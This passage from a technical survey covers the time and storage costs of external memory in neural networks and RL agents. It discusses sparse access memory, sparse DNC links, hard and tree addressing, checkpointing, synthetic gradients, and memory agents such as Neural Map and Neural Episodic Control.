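| Append-only writing | 2.16 MB | None needed | 8.6 MB | None needed |

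The episode on the right is four times as long, so the full set of copies is 16 times as large for the table and 64 times as large for the links.

Checkpointing reduces storage while keeping the gradient exact. Gruslys and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that divides the episode into about $\sqrt{T}$ stretches and saves the network's state only at the boundaries. When the backward run reaches a stretch, the program runs that stretch forwards again and saves the state at every step. It holds at most about $2\sqrt{T}$ copies at once, or 74 for 1,350 steps, and adds roughly one extra forward run. Storage still grows as $T^{1.5}$ for the table and $T^{2.5}$ for the links, so a long enough episode will still exhaust memory.

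A gradient window of 20 steps saves more, because the number of copies no longer depends on $T$. Each copy still grows with the table, so the links take 2.3 GB in the longer episode. The window also makes the gradient approximate, and it saves no time on the forward run, because every read still searches the whole table.

Append-only writing fills a new row at each step, as a memory network does. The table as it stood at step 700 is then simply the first 700 rows of the final table, so a single copy serves the whole backward run. A link matrix would be redundant, since the rows are already in the order of writing. The program does have to save the weightings of each read head, one number per filled row per step. That comes to 3.6 MB per head for 1,350 steps and 58 MB for 5,400, which is still quadratic but 800 times less than the copies of the table. (MERLIN's writing is nearly append-only.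 It also adds later information to older rows, which a program can undo by subtraction.)

With a sparse memory, the program can rewrite old rows without storing a full copy of the memory at each step. In the version that Rae and colleagues built, a head changes at most $K + 1$ rows per step. The program records those changes and reverses them one by one during the backward pass. With $K = 4$ and rows of 400 numbers, the record takes about 8 kB per step, or 11 MB for 1,350 steps and 43 MB for 5,400.

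Wayne and colleagues considered a far longer gap, in which an agent has to remember something from 24 hours earlier, and called exact backpropagation through time practically prohibitive in that case. At 15 steps a second, a day has about 1.3 million steps. Copying a table with one row per step at every step would take 2.7 million GB, and copying its link matrix would take over 3,000 times as much. An append-only table would take only 2.1 GB, which fits on an ordinary computer, but computing an exact gradient would also require saving the weightings, which would add 3,400 GB per head.

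Computing time is harder to reduce than storage. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each read head needs about $T^2 W$ multiplications to compare a key with the filled rows and average them. This comes to 0.7 billion multiplications for 1,350 steps and 12 billion for 5,400. Updating a full link matrix takes at least 2.5 billion for the shorter episode and 157 billion for the longer one, while the recurrent weights of an LSTM layer with 256 units take 0.35 billion and 1.4 billion.

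### Why reinforcement learning makes it worse

A transformer training on finished text can process all positions in parallel because the whole sequence is available from the start. An agent's next observation depends on its last action, so it has to take its steps one at a time, and any extra time per step delays everything after it. According to *MATE* (2026), recurrent networks use a constant amount of computation per step when acting but cannot process the steps of a training episode in parallel, while transformers need more computation as the context gets longer, both in training and in acting.

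Agents also often act on weaker hardware than they train on. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Efficient Transformers in Reinforcement Learning using Actor-Learner Distillation*, note that in large experiments agents often act on ordinary processors without accelerators, which limits network size. They used a small LSTM to act and trained it continually to imitate a larger transformer.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning act by generating text, which takes much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step, and reports 49% and 58% in two smaller tests of its own. These figures are for synchronous training, where the update must wait for the slowest episode. According to *WAR* (2026), the storage for a single long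 response can grow to tens of gigabytes, which forces the system to run fewer responses at once or recompute parts of them.

Many copies of the agent usually run at the same time, each with its own memory. Wayne and colleagues used 192 parallel workers. If each had saved a 1,350-row table and its links at every step, together they would have needed 2,450 GB. A 20-step window reduces this to 36 GB, and 192 append-only tables without links take 0.4 GB.

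Training repeats all of this computation over a very large number of steps. For a corridor of length 16, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps. An agent with 1,350-step episodes would complete only about 740 episodes in a million steps. If it gets one reward per episode, it has only that many rewards to learn from, and each reward also depends on luck.

Averaging the gradient over a larger batch of experience compensates for such noise. The gradient noise scale estimates how large a batch is worth using by comparing the random variation in the gradient with its average. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) reports a noise scale of at least 10 million for the five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2, and a lower one for the simpler one-against-one version. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), doubling the batch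 took twice as much computing power in almost all respects but made training less than twice as fast.

Longer episodes also seem to increase the noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that the noise scale of a method that learns without predicting future rewards grew with the length of the task. This result comes from three training runs, one for each setting. If it holds in general, a longer episode needs a larger batch, in addition to having more steps and requiring more computation per step when the table grows with the episode.

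Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a recurrent network's state depends on the weights that produced it, so each training update makes the existing state slightly out of date. The same is true of the rows in an external memory. With an update after every window of $\tau = 20$ steps, the network changes more than 60 times between writing the first rows and finishing a 1,350-step episode. Rebuilding the memory from the start after each update would take about $T^2/2\tau$ steps for an episode of length $T$, or roughly 46,000 steps instead of 1,350. MERLIN's workers fetch new weights after every window and keep the old rows, which avoids the extra computation but leaves the memory with a mixture of older and newer encodings.

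### The growth rates compared

The table below omits constant factors. Its last two columns show growth with episode length when the memory has one location per step. For a dense memory or a link matrix of fixed size, both entries would be $T$. The last column assumes an exact gradient for the whole episode and no recomputation.

| Memory | Time for one step | Storage while acting | Time for the episode | Storage while training |
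|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with $H$ units | $H^2$ | $H$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Dense memory matrix | $NW$ | $NW$ | $T^2$ | $T^2$ |
| Link matrix | $N^2$ | $N^2$ | $T^3$ | $T^3$ |
| Sparse memory with a search index | $(K + \log N)\,W$ | $NW$ | $T \log T$ | $T$ |
| Full attention, one layer | $tW$ at step $t$ | $tW$ at step $t$ | $T^2$ | $T$, or $T^2$ with saved weightings |
| Fixed summary, one layer | $W^2$ | $W^2$ | $T$ | $T$ |

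The sparse memory needs a search index because comparing the key with every row to find the $K$ best would still take $NW$ operations. An index that finds approximate matches takes time on the order of $\log N$. Without the index, a sparse memory saves storage in training, but its computing time still grows quadratically with the length of the episode.

Full attention has the same growth rates as an append-only memory, because its key-value cache is an append-only memory. A transformer has such a cache in every layer, so the constant factor is larger.

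A fixed summary replaces the growing table with a single matrix of constant size. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, describe the basic version, in which each step adds the product of a value vector and a key vector to the matrix. With $W = 400$, the matrix holds 160,000 numbers, or 0.64 MB. A key-value cache of the same width adds 800 numbers per step, so it is larger than the matrix after 200 steps and reaches 4.3 MB after 1,350. The difference is large even in small agents. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports 262 kB for a transformer's stored history after 1,024 steps and 128 bytes for a recurrent network's state.

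The summary's constant size makes its recall less precise. Once it has stored more keys than it has dimensions, the keys can't all be orthogonal, so retrieving one value also brings back parts of others. Irie and colleagues therefore combine a fixed summary with attention over a limited number of recent steps. This keeps both the storage needed while acting and the time per step constant.

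## From 2015: cheaper access to a large memory

Most of the computation in a dense memory goes to rows that hardly affect the result. In 2016, Rae and colleagues built sparse access memory, which keeps the table of the neural Turing machine (NTM) but reads and writes only a few rows at each step.

### Sparse access memory

To read, the controller emits a key, and the program finds the $K$ rows most similar to it, usually four or eight. With $S_t$ for this set of rows, the read vector is

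$$m_t = \sum_{i \in S_t} w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

All other rows have a weight of zero. The program never computes their similarity scores, so the softmax runs over the $K$ rows alone, which also makes reads sharper. With a key strength of 1 and a score of 0 for every other row, a perfect match gets 4% of the weight among 64 rows and 48% among four.

To find the best $K$ rows without checking all $N$, the program keeps a separate data structure called an index. For short rows, Rae and colleagues used randomised k-d trees, which repeatedly split the rows into two groups according to one of their numbers. A search follows the branches nearest to the key and checks a limited number of candidates. For long rows, they used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, so the search checks only the key's bucket. Both methods are approximate and can miss some of the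 best $K$ rows.

The write weighting adds a write gate $g^w_t$ to the least recently used rule of Santoro and colleagues:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t \big[\, g_t\, w^r_{t-1} + (1 - g_t)\, w^{lu}_t \,\big]$$

The gate $g_t$ divides each write between the rows the head has just read and the least recently accessed row. The network adds to the rows it has just read without erasing them, but clears the least recently accessed row before filling it. A write touches at most $K + 1$ rows. To find the least recently accessed row quickly, the program links all the rows in a ring. Any access with a weight above 0.005 moves a row to the back, and new content goes into the row at the front. This takes the same time whatever the size of the table.

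During training, the program records the few changes that each write makes instead of copying the table at every step. The backward pass starts with the final table, computes the gradients for the last step, undoes that step's changes, and continues step by step until the table is back in its initial state. If training uses a gradient window, the next window starts from the final table, so the program either copies that table before the backward pass or replays the recorded changes afterwards.

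A forward step takes time on the order of $\log N$, nearly all of it spent on the index. A backward step takes constant time because the forward pass has already found the $K$ rows. Each step adds a constant amount of storage on top of the table itself.

Rae and colleagues argue that no memory searched by content can improve on these growth rates. They cite lower bounds for any structure that stores $N$ vectors and guarantees to return one whose distance from the key is within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the smallest. Such a structure needs time on the order of $\log N$ per search and storage on the order of $N$. The argument treats $W$ and $K$ as constants, but searches with this guarantee quickly become slower as the vectors get longer. The k-d trees in the speed test checked only 32 candidates per search, which does not provide this guarantee. The bound also does not apply to a head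 that steps to the next row, because that head does not search.

### Speed, storage and learning

With a memory of a million rows of 32 numbers each, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds for the NTM and 7 milliseconds for sparse access memory, a speedup of about 1,600 times. Sparse access memory was still over 100 times faster than the NTM when it searched every row exactly instead of using the index. Most of the gain therefore came from updating only a few rows, and the index contributed at most another factor of 16.

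With 64,000 rows, a training sequence of 100 steps took 29 GiB for the NTM and 7.8 MiB for the sparse version, about 3,700 times less. (A GiB is 1,024 MiB.) Including the 53 MiB that the sparse network needed for its initial setup reduces the difference to nearly 500-fold. All the measurements come from an ordinary desktop processor. Graphics processors are much better at large dense multiplications than at scattered accesses, so the speedup would probably be smaller on them.

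Rae and colleagues tested whether the approximation hurts learning by comparing sparse access memory with a dense version that used almost the same write rule. They trained each network from 30 random starts on copying, associative recall and priority sorting. The sparse version learned copying about as fast as the dense one and the other two tasks faster, perhaps because its reads were sharper early in training. Setting $K$ to 4, 8 or 16 made no significant difference.

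The researchers then made the tasks longer, doubling the maximum difficulty whenever the network's loss fell below a threshold. The sparse networks had two million memory rows and the dense ones had 64, but both used about the same amount of physical memory in training. On associative recall, sparse access memory progressed to sequences of more than 4,000 steps, with backpropagation through the entire sequence. This is a fair comparison of what one computer can train, but it does not separate the effect of sparse access from the effect of having many more rows.

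In a further experiment, sparse access memory was trained on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, then tested on sequences of 200,000. Its error was well below the 48 bits expected by chance. This is evidence that it learned a procedure that carries over to longer sequences, though not that its recall was perfect.

In the Omniglot handwriting task, a network has to learn arbitrary labels for new characters. In episodes with 100 characters, sparse access memory mislabelled roughly 20% of images, compared with about 40% for the dense networks. All the networks with external memory stayed well above chance with 500 characters, about four times as many as in training. Rae and colleagues attribute the sparse network's better results to its larger memory table.

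### What sparse access gives up

A dense read gives every row a gradient in proportion to its weight, while a sparse read gives one only to the $K$ selected rows, which Rae and colleagues note are a negligible fraction of a large table. Leaving out a typical row makes little difference, because its weight in a dense read would have been tiny, but the row that matters may be among those left out. Suppose $K$ is 4 and the corridor agent stored the sign in a row that ranks fifth at step 1,000. The reward then produces no gradient for bringing the key closer to that row or for changing the write at step 1, whereas a dense read would produce a weak one.

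The small tasks hardly test this weakness. The networks had four heads that each read four rows, so they could read up to 16 rows per step, while associative recall began with only three to six pairs. Even with poor keys, a network might have been able to read most of what it had stored at that stage. The curriculum lengthened the sequences only after the network had learned to retrieve what it needed. An agent that faces long episodes and rare rewards from the start has no easy early stage in which to learn this.

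Every write changes a row's content and therefore its place in the index, so the program has to update the index too. The index can also become unbalanced, so the program rebuilds it after every $N$ insertions. Searching and updating the index takes more computation than any other part of the network. Agents acting in parallel would each need their own index.

### Sparse links

A differentiable neural computer (DNC) still needs a lot of computation with a sparse table, because it also has a link matrix. Graves and colleagues published an approximation with the DNC that keeps only the $K$ largest write weights and the $K$ largest precedence weights, rescales each set to sum to one, and deletes any link below $1/K$. With $K = 8$, for example, it deletes links below 0.125.

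They tested this by training DNCs to copy sequences of up to 100 vectors, with 20 runs for each setting. The error curves for $K = 5$ did not differ systematically from those for the full matrix, and values of $K$ from 2 to 20 gave similar results. Copying suits the approximation, because a network that writes each vector to a single row needs only one link from each row to the next. If a network spread its writes over many rows, the approximation would discard more.

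This version still sorts all $N$ weights at every step. Rae and colleagues removed that cost in the sparse differentiable neural computer, which combines the reads and writes of sparse access memory with two sparse tables of links, one for moving forwards and one for moving backwards. Each row of these tables holds at most eight links, and more brought no benefit. The forward table follows the rule

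$$F_t(i,j) = \big(1 - w^w_t(i)\big)\, F_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

The DNC's rule also subtracts $w^w_t(j)$, which removes old links from a row that the network is overwriting. Without that term, an update affects only a few rows of the table, but outdated links can survive. In the earlier example of writes to locations 2, 4 and 1, a second write to location 2 makes the DNC delete the link from 2 to 4. This rule keeps the link, so a head moving forwards from the new content in location 2 would land on location 4. This matters little if the table is so large that the network rarely reuses a row. Rae and colleagues expected tables that large, and left out the DNC's free gates for the same reason.

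With 2,048 memory locations, the sparse version was about 440 times faster than the DNC and used about 240 times less memory. The comparison could not include larger tables because the DNC soon exceeded the computer's 32 GiB of memory.

To keep the program simple, no gradient is passed through the links. The network can still learn when to follow a link and what to store in the row it leads to, but it gets no signal that a different pattern of writes would have produced a more useful chain of links.

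The following table gives their error rates on the bAbI questions, with one network trained on all 20 tasks together.

| Network | Best run (tasks failed) | Mean of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% (17) | 28.7% ± 0.5 |
| NTM | 17.5% (13) | 26.6% ± 3.7 |
| DNC | 5.2% (4) | 12.8% ± 4.7 |
| Sparse access memory | 4.1% (2) | 11.5% ± 5.9 |
| Dense version of sparse access memory | 3.3% (2) | 8.7% ± 6.4 |
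| Sparse DNC | 2.9% (1) | 6.4% ± 2.5 |

The dense version did slightly better than sparse access memory, but the difference is small compared with the spread between runs. The sparse DNC beat the original DNC by a larger margin, but the two also choose which rows to write to differently, so sparsity may not be the cause. The sparse DNC differs from sparse access memory mainly in its links, and its mean error is about half as high. That is hard to reconcile with Franke and colleagues' later finding that a DNC without links did about as well on bAbI. Neither result shows how well the sparse links work when a task requires recalling a long sequence in order.

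### Choosing a single row

Hard addressing goes further and accesses one row at a time. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network a memory tape whose head moves back one cell, stays put or moves forward one cell. Access time doesn't depend on the length of the tape. Backpropagation cannot train the choice of move, so they treated each move as an action and trained the choice with Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient rule. The reward was the log probability the network gave to the correct output. They used ordinary backpropagation to train the content the network wrote.

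Reinforce gives the right gradient on average, but individual estimates are very noisy because each reward depends on a long series of random moves. Zaremba and Sutskever needed several methods to reduce the noise, including a second LSTM that read the whole input in advance and predicted the reward. They also needed a curriculum, without which the network solved only sequences of about five symbols.

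With an LSTM controller, the network learned only two of five simple tasks, copying and removing repeated symbols. It learned all five once it had direct connections that copy symbols between the input, the memory and the output. Only one of the five, reversing a sequence that the network could read just once, used the memory tape. The network failed at long addition, and it found an ad hoc method for sorting that relied heavily on the controller's state. It learned each task within 20,000 updates or not at all. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern for a later system.

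Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, compared soft and hard addressing in the same network. The hard version samples one row from the softmax weighting during training and takes the row with the highest weight afterwards. It still computes a weight for every row, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search, but the comparison shows how hard addressing affects learning. The table gives mean errors on bAbI, with a separate network for each task.

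| Controller | Soft addressing | Hard addressing |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one access per step | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Recurrent, three accesses per step | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| Feedforward | 12.8% | 68.3% |

Hard addressing did slightly better than soft addressing with a recurrent controller and far worse with a feedforward one. A recurrent controller can keep some facts in its hidden state while it learns to use the table, but a feedforward controller can store them only in the table. Starting with soft addressing and gradually switching to hard choices reduced the feedforward controller's error from 68.3% to 37.8%. Training entirely with soft addressing and switching to hard choices only for the test gave an error of 57.2%, so the trained network must have relied on averages over several rows.

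### A memory arranged as a tree

Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, put the memory locations at the leaves of a binary tree. Each inner node holds a vector that summarises the two nodes below it. To access the memory, the network starts at the top and goes left or right at each node, based on the node's summary and the controller's state. Reaching one of a million locations takes 20 steps. After a write, the network recomputes only the summaries on the path back to the top.

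They trained the decisions with Reinforce, using up to 32 locations. When sorting, the network made at least one mistake in 0.04% of sequences, against 25% for an LSTM with soft attention and 99% for a plain LSTM. With 128 locations and inputs two to four times longer than in training, it reversed every sequence correctly and made a mistake in 2.48% of merged lists. Addition was the only task on which it didn't generalize well to longer inputs.

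In these tasks the network received the complete input before it started, which is not possible for an agent. A second set of experiments is closer to an agent's situation, because the memory started empty and received one operation at a time. The tree learned to act as a stack and as a queue, and it made no errors even with four times as many locations as in training.

Andrychowicz and Kurach also built a soft version that visits every leaf and weights it by its probability. It was slightly easier to train but took time proportional to $N$ and generalised less well to larger memories. They acknowledge that looking up an arbitrary item by its content may be difficult for a tree. The summary at the top must show which half of the memory holds the item, and a short vector cannot describe thousands of unrelated items. Sorting requires much less information in the summaries, since each only has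 to hold the smallest remaining item.

### Cheaper training without changing the memory

Recomputation keeps the dense memory and its exact gradient, and saves only storage. The method of Gruslys and colleagues finds the best states to keep for any storage budget. Let $C(t, s)$ be the number of forward steps needed for a sequence of length $t$ when there is room for $s$ states. Then

$$C(t,s) = \min_{1 \le y < t} \big[\, y + C(t-y,\, s-1) + C(y,\, s) \,\big]$$

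With room for $s$ saved states, the program runs forward $y$ steps and saves the state there. It handles the later part of the sequence with the remaining $s - 1$ places, then frees the saved state and handles the earlier part with all $s$. Solving the formula for short sequences first gives the best $y$ for longer ones. For 1,000 steps and 50 saved states, the program needs at most 3,000 forward steps, compared with 500,500 when there is room for only one state.

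With an external memory, each saved state has to include the whole table. Fifty copies of a 2.16 MB table take a manageable 108 MB, but every forward step still searches all the rows, and recomputation repeats many of those steps.

Synthetic gradients instead try to repair the damage done by a short gradient window. Truncation treats the influence of the current state on all losses beyond the window as zero. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, trained a small network to predict that influence from the hidden state. With $\ell_k$ for the loss at step $k$ and $\hat\delta$ for a prediction, the training target at step $t$ is

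$$\delta_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{t+\tau} \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial h_t} + \hat\delta_{t+\tau}\, \frac{\partial h_{t+\tau}}{\partial h_t}$$

The first term is the true gradient within the next window, and the second is the gradient predicted at the end of that window, propagated back to its start. Information about distant losses can therefore move back one window at a time as training continues, much as predictions of future reward do in reinforcement learning.

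With a window of three steps, an LSTM solved the repeat copy task only up to length 5. Adding synthetic gradients raised this to 33, and training the network to predict its later synthetic gradients as well raised it to 59. The improvement on plain copying was smaller, with the length rising from 8 to 14 and then 17. When predicting text letter by letter, an LSTM with a five-step window and both additions matched one with a 20-step window, using 58% of the data and half the time.

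These sequences are far shorter than the 1,000-step corridor. With 20-step windows, the prediction would have to pass through about 50 windows to connect the reward with the sign, and errors could build up. An external memory also makes the prediction harder, because the table is part of the state. For a table of 1,350 rows of 400 numbers, the predictor would have to output 540,000 gradients, unless it ignored most of the table.

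Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, proved that training with synthetic gradients converges for linear networks, including deep ones. In practical feedforward networks, they found that it produced internal representations very different from those produced by ordinary backpropagation.

### Sparse tables in language models

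Language models have recently adopted large tables with sparse access, but most of these tables serve a different purpose. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. At each position, it applies several fixed hash functions to the last few tokens, and each result is the number of a row to fetch. The model needs no search or index because the tokens alone determine the rows. It then compares the fetched vectors with its hidden state to set a gate that suppresses them when they don't fit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks.

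The rows of an Engram table are trained weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. They can store information about common phrases from the training data, but they cannot record which way a sign pointed in the current episode. The table therefore adds to the model's general knowledge but does not help with partial observability.

Two other designs from 2026 do write to a sparse table during use. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) updates the selected rows by gradient descent as it reads text one chunk at a time, training them to return the new content. Zhao and Jones trained the model on sequences of 4,000 tokens, and it could still retrieve isolated facts from texts of 128,000. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) uses forget and input gates to update a few of $N$ rows at each step.

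Both designs select rows with product keys. The layer computes two lists of $\sqrt{N}$ scores, and each row's score is the sum of one entry from each list. For a million rows, the layer needs only two lists of 1,000 scores, and it can find the best rows by combining the highest entries of each list.

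## 2016–2017: the first deep reinforcement-learning agents with external memory

Agents with external memory predate differentiable memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave an agent extra bits that it could set or clear with its actions and see in its next observation. In the main example, a cart drives along a track from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The positions in between look alike, and the cart cannot see whether it is loaded. The agent can solve this with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

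The agent can either use a time step to change a memory bit instead of moving, or change its memory and move in the same step. With 10 bits, the first option adds about 10 actions to the set the agent chooses from, while the second multiplies the size of that set by 1,024. Peshkin and colleagues chose the first option.

Because writing to memory is an action, the policy-gradient rule can reinforce it directly. In the corridor task, the return from step 1 includes the prize at step 1,000, so the agent can learn to store the sign without backpropagation through time. Noise makes this difficult, because an agent that accidentally flips the bit in 1% of steps would leave it almost random by the end of the corridor.

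With one bit of memory, the cart learned the shortest route in most runs. Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point, where picking up a load ruined the trial. A method close to the basic policy-gradient rule still consistently found a near-optimal route, but the SARSA method did not, because it penalized every action in a failed trial equally.

The approach did not scale to harder tasks. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *The act of remembering*: the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of bits, and the agent can record things that never happened. Their agents instead chose at each step whether to push the current observation into a small buffer. On two corridor-navigation tasks, agents with a six-observation buffer succeeded, while LSTM agents did no better than chance. Long gaps would remain hard, because an untrained agent that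 stores half of its observations would push the sign out of a six-observation buffer after about 12 steps.

Agents built on language models have revived memory actions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes systems that use rewards to learn when to trim or summarise their stored text, and the agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) keep their memory in files they edit. Even an agent with no memory actions can benefit from marks it leaves behind. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), Martin, Mince and colleagues found that a fading trail behind the agent let a smaller learner match a larger one with no trail.

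Among the best-known deep reinforcement-learning agents with external memory from 2016 and 2017, only the differentiable neural computer (DNC) that solved Mini-SHRDLU learned where to write. The other agents' designers fixed where they would write, in three different ways.

### Keeping the last few observations

Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues (2016), in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft*, built mazes in the video game Minecraft, which the agent saw as a series of small first-person images. The agents learned by Q-learning. A network predicts the discounted return $Q$ that will follow each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Training moves the prediction for the chosen action towards

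$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees next and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.99.

The memory holds the last $N$ observations. An image network turns each one into a vector $e$, and two trained matrices turn that vector into a key and a value. The agent reads the memory by softmax attention, as in an end-to-end memory network. Each new observation replaces the oldest, so the agent does not have to learn a write operation.

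Oh and colleagues compared three ways of producing the query. The simplest version computes it from the current image alone. The recurrent version uses the hidden state of an LSTM, which can take earlier images into account. The feedback version also gives the LSTM the vector $m_{t-1}$ that the agent read at the previous step:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}\big([e_t, m_{t-1}],\, h_{t-1}\big)$$

Each read can therefore depend on the one before, like the hops of a memory network, but with one hop per time step.

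The first test was a corridor with a coloured block at one end that showed which of two goals was correct. The agents trained in corridors 5, 7 and 9 blocks long, with a memory of 11 observations. For the longer test corridors, the researchers enlarged the memory to 49 observations without retraining. In a second test, the agent had to judge whether two rooms had the same pattern of coloured blocks. The third used random mazes, with 1,000 maps for training and 1,000 larger ones for testing. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on maps outside its training set.

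| Test | Stacked images | LSTM | Memory | Memory and LSTM | Memory, LSTM and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 20 blocks | 48.3% | 63.6% | 97.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Corridor, 40 blocks | 46.6% | 59.2% | 77.2% | 71.3% | 89.0% |
| New room patterns | 60.1% | 49.2% | 69.3% | 62.3% | 91.8% |
| Larger maze, one fixed goal | 70.0% | 63.0% | 54.3% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Larger maze, goal shown by a block | 49.4% | 38.5% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
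| Larger maze, two goals in an order shown by a block | 39.1% | 30.2% | 34.4% | 49.5% | 51.5% |

Memory helped most when the agent had to recall a particular sight, and gave no advantage when it only had to search for a fixed goal. Feedback was useful in the pattern test, where the simplest memory agent scored 99.0% on the training patterns but 69.3% on new ones. That agent attended to both rooms in a single read, which returns an average of the two that can't be used to tell whether they match. The feedback agent shifted its attention from one room to the other over several steps.

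Even with memory, the feedback agent did worse on unfamiliar maps. On the last task in the table, it succeeded in 87.4% of training mazes, 63.8% of new mazes of the same size and 51.5% of larger ones. All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because Oh and colleagues averaged the ten best saved versions of each network and, for the corridor and the mazes, chose them by their results on unseen maps.

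With $N$ fixed, computation grows linearly with $T$, but the agent loses old events completely. With 49 rows, the sign in the 1,000-step corridor would be gone by step 51. The designer therefore has to know in advance how far back the agent will need to remember. Training also has to process every stored image. When Parisotto and Salakhutdinov tried this kind of memory in the video game Doom, with a larger image network, they ran out of computer memory beyond 16 observations.

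### One location for each place

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Neural Map*, made the memory a grid laid over the environment, with one location for each place. In their two-dimensional mazes, the grid had 15 by 15 locations of 32 numbers each, so $N = 225$ and $W = 32$. At each step, with $s_t$ for the encoded observation and $p_t$ for the agent's position, the agent does three things:

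1. The **global read** passes the whole grid through a convolutional network, the kind used for images, and returns one summary vector $g_t$.
2. The **context read** computes a query from $s_t$ and $g_t$, compares it with every location and returns the softmax average $m_t$. It can answer a question such as whether the agent has seen a similar landmark before.
3. The **local write** replaces the vector at the agent's own position and leaves every other location unchanged:

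$$M_{t+1}(p_t) = f\big(s_t,\, g_t,\, m_t,\, M_t(p_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is a trained network. The policy then uses $g_t$, $m_t$ and the newly written vector. A second version of the write has a trained gate $z_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, that mixes the new content $\hat m_t$ with the old:

$$M_{t+1}(p_t) = (1 - z_t) \odot M_t(p_t) + z_t \odot \hat m_t$$

The network learns what to write, but the agent's position determines where it writes. Content cannot fade while the agent is elsewhere, which avoids the gradual erasure that can occur in a neural Turing machine. In the corridor, the sign would stay intact in the row for the starting position. But if the grid had only 32 locations for the 1,000 positions, the agent would write to that row about 31 times before leaving it, and the gate would have to keep later writes from erasing the sign.

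As with other dense memories, each step takes time proportional to $N$, but here $N$ depends only on the size and resolution of the map. An agent that wanders through the same maze for 100,000 steps still needs 225 locations.

The main test was another maze task in which a coloured marker near the start showed which of two goals was correct. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained each agent for 160 million steps and tested it on 1,000 new mazes. The LSTM's score is much lower in the preprint than in the version of *Neural Map* presented at the ICLR conference in 2018. Stöckel (2018) reproduces the results from the conference version in lecture slides.

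| Memory | All test mazes, 2017 preprint | All test mazes, 2018 version | Largest mazes, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 57.4% | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Last 32 observations | 83.4% | 87.4% | 74.6% |
| Neural Map, plain write | 91.7% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Neural Map, gated write | 96.4% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Neural Map, gated write, 8-by-8 grid | Not reported | 97.3% | 95.8% |

The gated map's advantage over the LSTM shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, so most of the original gap came from a weak LSTM baseline. On the largest mazes, the map still led by about 11 points. The 8-by-8 grid did slightly better than the full one, although each of its locations covered three or four positions.

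In Doom, an agent with a coarse map grid could face a wall and turn left and right indefinitely because its position on the map did not change. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov added an LSTM to keep track of recent actions. In the 2018 results, this combination reached the correct goal in 70.3% of the largest Doom mazes, compared with 60.3% for the LSTM alone and 59.8% for Oh and colleagues' feedback agent. The map's advantage was larger when the agent had to return to the same goal as often as possible. In the smallest mazes, the map agent earned an average reward of 17.4, compared with 7.3 for the LSTM.

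The design requires the agent's exact position, which is often unavailable on a robot. A variant keeps the agent at the centre of the grid and shifts the contents whenever it moves, so it needs only the agent's velocity. Anything shifted past the edge is lost. In Doom, the variant did about as well as the fixed map, scoring 72.2% in the largest mazes. *EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach further by projecting image features onto a map seen from above.

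The greater loss is generality. If an agent stands still while ten signs appear one after another, it writes all ten to the same location and leaves the other 224 unused. The map also has no natural place to store information from tasks without a spatial layout, such as following a conversation. Some recent Minecraft agents record both places and events. *WISE* (2026) extends one such memory with a graph intended to show why a past event matters to a future task.

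### A table of past returns

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, used memory for a different purpose, to speed up learning. Deep Q-learning agents needed more than 200 hours of play on Atari video games to match a person's performance after two hours, partly because gradient descent changes the weights slowly and partly because the one-step rule above passes information about a reward back only one step at a time.

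Their agent, NEC, has a separate table for each action. A convolutional network turns the current screen into a key $h$. Each row $i$ holds the key $h_i$ of an earlier situation and a value $v_i$, an estimate of the return that followed the action there. To evaluate an action, the agent finds the $K = 50$ nearest keys in that action's table, using an approximate nearest-neighbour index, and averages their values:

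$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w(i)\, v_i, \qquad w(i) = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}$$

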